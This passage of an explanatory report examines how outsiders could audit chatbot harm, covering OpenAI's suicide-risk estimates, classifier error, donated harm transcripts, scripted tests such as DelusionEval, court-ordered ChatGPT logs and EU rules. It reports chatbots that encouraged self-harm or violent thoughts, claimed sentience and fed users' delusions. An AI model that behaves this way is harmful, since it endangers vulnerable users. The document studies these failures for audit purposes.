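OpenAI estimated these rates by writing detailed guides to the warning signs, asking outside clinicians to review its definitions, and using an automated system to flag conversations. It called the results an initial analysis that could change significantly as its methods improved. It also warned that false alarms can outnumber real cases when a condition is rare, which was also a problem in the counts of Grok's images of children.

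Suppose that 150 of 100,000 users show signs of suicidal planning, and that the system catches 120 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users, it adds about 100 false cases, and the reported rate is 0.22 percent. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000, the reported rate is 0.13 percent. OpenAI could correct for these errors by having people review a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations. But it published no error rates with its estimates, and outsiders can't measure them because they don't have access to the system or the conversations.

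The 0.15 percent figure also measures distress rather than harm. Some of those 1.2 million people may have received good advice from ChatGPT, including the number of a crisis line. An auditor would want to know how often it answered badly, but for real conversations OpenAI disclosed only an estimate that its updated safeguards and model had cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards by 65 percent. That could be a drop from 10 percent to 3.5 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent. At one response for each of the 1.2 million users, the remaining bad responses would number 42,000 a week in the first case and 4,200 in the second.

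OpenAI published results from a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The new model met the company's standards 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the previous model. But OpenAI had chosen conversations that were likely to go wrong, and it cautioned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The standards are also debatable, since the clinicians who graded responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

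The yearly rate also can't be calculated from the weekly rate alone. In a stable group of users, a weekly rate of 0.15 percent could mean a yearly rate anywhere from 0.15 percent, if the same people were in crisis every week, to 7.8 percent, if they were different people each week.

### Why outsiders can't repeat the count

An auditor needs a sample of about 64,000 users to estimate a rate of 0.15 percent to within 0.03 percentage points. The margin-of-error formula used for Grok's images, solved for sample size, gives 1.96² × 0.0015 × 0.9985 ÷ 0.0003², or about 63,900. About 96 of those users would show signs of suicidal planning.

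The formula works only if the auditor draws the users at random from everyone who used ChatGPT that week and can read all their conversations, which only OpenAI can do. Recruiting 64,000 volunteers would not be equivalent. If people in crisis were half as likely as others to volunteer, the auditor would find a rate of about 0.075 percent, and recruiting more volunteers would not correct the error.

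Ninety-six users are also too few to estimate failure rates precisely. If ChatGPT answered 10 of them badly, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 percent. To find out whether it failed women more often than men, the auditor would have to divide the 96 again by sex, which a log may not reveal.

### Conversations that users made public

ChatGPT users can create a public link to a conversation, and the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that preserves web pages, has saved many of the linked pages. Washington Post reporters downloaded 93,268 of these chats and studied those that were mainly in English for *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here’s what people really use it for*, published in November 2025. According to the methodology quoted in *ChatGPT usage*, they classified a random 500 by topic themselves, with a margin of error of 4.36 percentage points, and used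 AI to classify 2,000.

Such a sample can show which topics are common, but it is too small to detect rare ones reliably. If 0.15 percent of conversations involved suicidal planning, a random sample of 500 would have a nearly 50 percent chance of including none of them.

A chat entered the collection only if its user created a link and the Archive saved the page. People may share an answer because it is useful, funny or alarming, while someone in a crisis may share nothing. But The Washington Post noted that many users may not have realized their chats would stay public. In July 2025 OpenAI removed an option that let shared chats appear in Google searches, saying that people had exposed some by accident. The collection therefore mixes chats that people wanted to show with chats they thought few others would see, and nobody knows whether it overrepresents or underrepresents intimate conversations.

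Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Has Problems Saying No* contrasts the Post's findings with OpenAI's claim that fewer than 3 percent of messages involve users working through emotions. It suggests that different methods or self-selection could explain the difference. The unit matters too, because the Post counted conversations and OpenAI counted messages. If someone mentions a divorce once in a long chat about tax forms, OpenAI would count one emotional message, while the Post might count the whole conversation as emotional.

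Willison (2024), in *What do people really ask chatbots?*, describes WildChat as a collection of 1 million ChatGPT-style conversations gathered and released by the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit. The institute let people use OpenAI's models for free on a website if they agreed to let it publish their chats. In 2024, Post reporters sorted a random sample of 458 WildChat queries and found that 21 percent were creative writing and role-play, 18 percent homework help and 7 percent coding.

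Researchers consider WildChat largely representative of how people use chatbots, according to The Washington Post's *What do people really ask chatbots?*. That may be true for homework, but it is less likely for secrets, because everyone in the collection had agreed to have their conversations published. People who form a long attachment to one chatbot also had little reason to form one on a research site.

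### Transcripts from people who report harm

Some researchers have asked directly for chat logs from the worst cases. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Some had answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group. Journalists referred some participants whose cases they had investigated, and the journalists' reporting matched the logs.

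An AI model labeled the messages. It found signs of delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of users' messages, and claims or hints that the chatbot was sentient in 21.2 percent of the chatbots' messages. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56 percent of those cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10 percent. The paper gives two different figures, 33 and 17 percent, for the share of cases in which the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts. The lower figure may be an error, since 16.7 percent is also the share in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

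These transcripts contain the actual words that chatbots wrote to people who came to harm, which no provider's statistics include. But they can't show how common such exchanges are. Moore and colleagues also excluded logs without signs of delusion, so delusions appear in all 19 because the study required them.

It is also hard to tell from these logs which behavior is dangerous. Conversations tended to continue more than twice as long after a romantic message, but people who were already deeply involved may have sent more romantic messages and more messages overall. A researcher would need, for comparison, logs from people who had similar conversations and came to no harm. If chatbots flattered the harmed and unharmed users equally often, flattery alone would not explain the difference between them.

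The study does offer a rare public check on how well AI classifies suicidal and violent messages. Two researchers read every message the model had given either label. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal labels but only 82 of the 133 violent ones, so more than a third of the violent labels were wrong. OpenAI's system may do better or worse, but outsiders have no such figures for it.

Medical records are another possible source. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Hospital records provide a denominator, the number of patients treated, but the notes mention a chatbot only if the patient brings it up and the psychiatrist writes it down.

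### Tests that outsiders script

An auditor who can't read real conversations can still send a chatbot messages and study the replies. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built such a test from 589 excerpts of donated transcripts, most about 20 messages long. They gave each model the original conversation up to one of the user's messages and recorded its reply. Another model then judged whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviors. OpenAI and Google helped fund the work.

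| | Replies with delusional content | Replies that facilitated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | Under 1% |

Tests like this are good for comparing models because every model gets the same messages. They can also isolate the effect of one factor, such as conversation length. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. A test that uses only short conversations may therefore make a model look safer than it is for the people who use it most.

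However, a failure rate in a test doesn't measure how often users are harmed. Suppose a model fails in 30 percent of scripted crises. If one real conversation in 1,000 involves such a crisis, 100 million conversations would produce 30,000 failures, but if one in 100,000 does, they would produce 300. An auditor can measure the failure rate without the provider's help but needs the logs to learn how often crises occur. The test's failure rate also may not apply to ordinary crises, because the researchers picked excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly.

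That choice probably explains part of the gap between the original replies and GPT-4o's second attempt. GPT-4o had written about 64 percent of the originals. A model's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so if researchers select its bad replies and ask again, the new ones will look better on average. The rest may come from features of the ChatGPT app that the test lacked, such as memory of past conversations and OpenAI's instructions to the model, but the test can't separate the two explanations.

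Researchers disagree more broadly about how much an auditor can learn from queries. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them send inputs and read outputs. With the model's internal weights, an auditor can search more efficiently for inputs that cause failures, or retrain the model to reveal abilities that normally stay hidden. Documents about the model's development and use, including the company's own test results, can help an auditor decide what to test.

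*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access. Queries provide concrete evidence about a particular system, work on any kind of model, and carry fewer risks than handing over a model's internals. The paper leaves open when auditors need more. It also claims that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. The GPT-4o result is a reason to doubt this, unless the auditor tests the product people use, with its memory and instructions.

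Access to the weights would not let an auditor measure how often harm occurs either, because the weights contain no record of what people ask today. Of the kinds of access Casper and colleagues discuss, information about how people use the deployed system comes closest to what an auditor of harm needs.

### Twenty million conversations

One group of outsiders, the publishers suing OpenAI, has obtained a large sample of ChatGPT logs. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles, and other publishers followed. They wanted the logs to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work.

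In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) says it keeps old conversations in compressed storage, where it can search only a few details such as the date. The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted 20 million. They chose the conversations from a list of those searchable details. OpenAI describes the result as a random sample of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024.

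OpenAI then offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. The publishers estimated that these made up 0.001 to 0.006 percent of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million conversations. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her rulings on January 5, 2026, finding them neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law.

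Wang reasoned that chats without the publishers' articles could still matter to OpenAI's defense of fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying. An auditor would want those chats too, because they are the denominator. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards she relied on:

- OpenAI would produce 20 million logs instead of tens of billions.
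- It would remove identifying details from them.
- A protective order would limit how the publishers could use them.

The logs are for "attorneys' eyes only", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. OpenAI says the Times's outside lawyers and their technical consultants would have access. Belanger (2026) reports in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* that they can search the sample but may not copy or print irrelevant material. The Times's own reporters therefore can't use the logs to investigate whether ChatGPT harms people.

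The sample would be large enough for such a study. If 0.15 percent of its conversations involved suicidal planning, the sample would include about 30,000 of them, and the sampling error would be less than 0.002 percentage points. But according to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample omits temporary chats, deleted chats and Enterprise accounts. People may delete the conversations that matter most to an audit of suicide risk. The sample also ends 11 months before OpenAI published its estimate.

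On January 15, Wang called the volume of OpenAI's redactions of identifying details "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them quickly, according to Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*. Heavy redaction would especially damage an audit for bias, since a name or a personal detail may be the only clue to a user's race or sex.

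In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding evidence, O'Brien and Noveck report in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). They also alleged that OpenAI had deleted billions of relevant conversations or made them unsearchable, Brittain reported for Reuters. OpenAI maintains in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it has complied with the order to produce the 20 million logs.

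Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* that the publishers allege OpenAI had already assembled about 78 million anonymized conversations for its own use before the Times sued. If the allegation is true, preparing a large sample for researchers is practical. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that in early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright questions.

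Courts can also order a provider to release a single user's logs. On December 3, 2026, a federal judge in California ordered OpenAI to release the ChatGPT conversations of the teenager who carried out the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that victims' families and the provincial government are among those suing the company. Such logs may show what a chatbot told one person, but not how often it responds that way to others.

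### The case for keeping logs closed

OpenAI argued in court that people use ChatGPT to draft intimate letters, ask about their immigration status and manage their money, and that these users had no part in the lawsuit. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* criticizes the fact that nobody asked or notified the users, and questions whether anonymization will protect them. That doubt is reasonable, because deleting a name does little to hide a user's identity if the user also describes a rare illness, a small town and an employer.

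The Times also objected when OpenAI asked for logs of the newspaper's AI use. It said it would have to review more than 80,000 entries, which Wang estimated would take over 1,300 hours and cost more than $1 million. *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) explains that she refused OpenAI's request because the logs were not relevant to the central issue and the cost was disproportionate. In both rulings she weighed relevance against burden and did not treat chatbot logs as exempt from discovery.

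Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, questions OpenAI's commitment to privacy in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, arguing that a company that really cared about it would not collect and keep so much data. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action by two users who allege that third-party companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

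Privacy is a strong reason not to publish chat logs or hand them to anyone who sues. It is a weaker reason to keep a few vetted researchers from compiling counts from them under supervision, since OpenAI already does such counting itself.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs mainly for AI systems other than chatbots. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, must record events automatically. Providers and the organizations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A national authority can demand the logs if it gives its reasons, but it must keep any trade secrets in them confidential. The act gives reporters and researchers no right to see the logs.

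Most of these duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. The dates matter little for private conversations, because a general-purpose chatbot that people talk to about their problems is not on the high-risk list. Even for high-risk systems, the act does not generally require logs to include the full text of what users type.

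Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including the companies behind the largest chatbots, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These incidents include deaths and serious harm to health, but a company can report only those it learns about. The act does not require the reports to be public, and like the American crash reports, they would not show how much use there was per incident.

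### Counting without reading

The AI Act has no equivalent of the EU rule that lets researchers request data from X. Moore and colleagues, who collected the 19 users' transcripts, want companies to share anonymized records of harm with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories. The records would include borderline cases, which could reveal early warning signs. Researchers would have far more data than the 19 users' transcripts, but if a company chose which cases to deposit, they would miss whatever its own system missed. They would therefore also need a random sample of ordinary conversations.

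Researchers may not have to read the conversations. In Amsterdam, reporters designed tests of the welfare model, and the city ran them and returned only totals. OpenAI similarly offered the Times searches of the 20 million chats and summary data on how people had used ChatGPT in them. The publishers turned this down, but totals might be enough for a study of harm.

Totals can still expose someone, for example if a researcher asks for the same count with and without one user. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer, so that the answer would be almost as likely if any one person's data were missing. At a strict setting that limits the change in likelihood to about 10 percent, the noise in a count of users would stay within 30 users 95 percent of the time. This noise would be larger than the sampling error of about 19 in a sample of 64,000 with 96 people in crisis,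 but would hardly matter in a sample of 6.4 million with 9,600 people in crisis. Each answer reveals a little more, so the provider has to limit how many queries it answers.

Adding noise to the counts protects users, but auditors still can't tell whether the provider counted honestly or accurately. They could test the system by holding 1,000 scripted conversations with clear signs of suicidal planning from ordinary accounts, and only afterward asking the provider how many the system flagged. If it flagged 600, it would be missing about 40 percent of such cases. Auditors could test for false alarms the same way, using harmless conversations. They would also need permission to read some real flagged and unflagged conversations, because people in crisis may not write like the people in the scripts.

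OpenAI plans to add client-side encryption, which would keep a user's messages unreadable even to the company, and to build fully automated systems to detect safety problems. It says a small team might still review the most serious cases. Under this plan, an outside auditor could test the automated systems with scripted conversations, but could not draw a random sample of real ones to see what those systems had missed.
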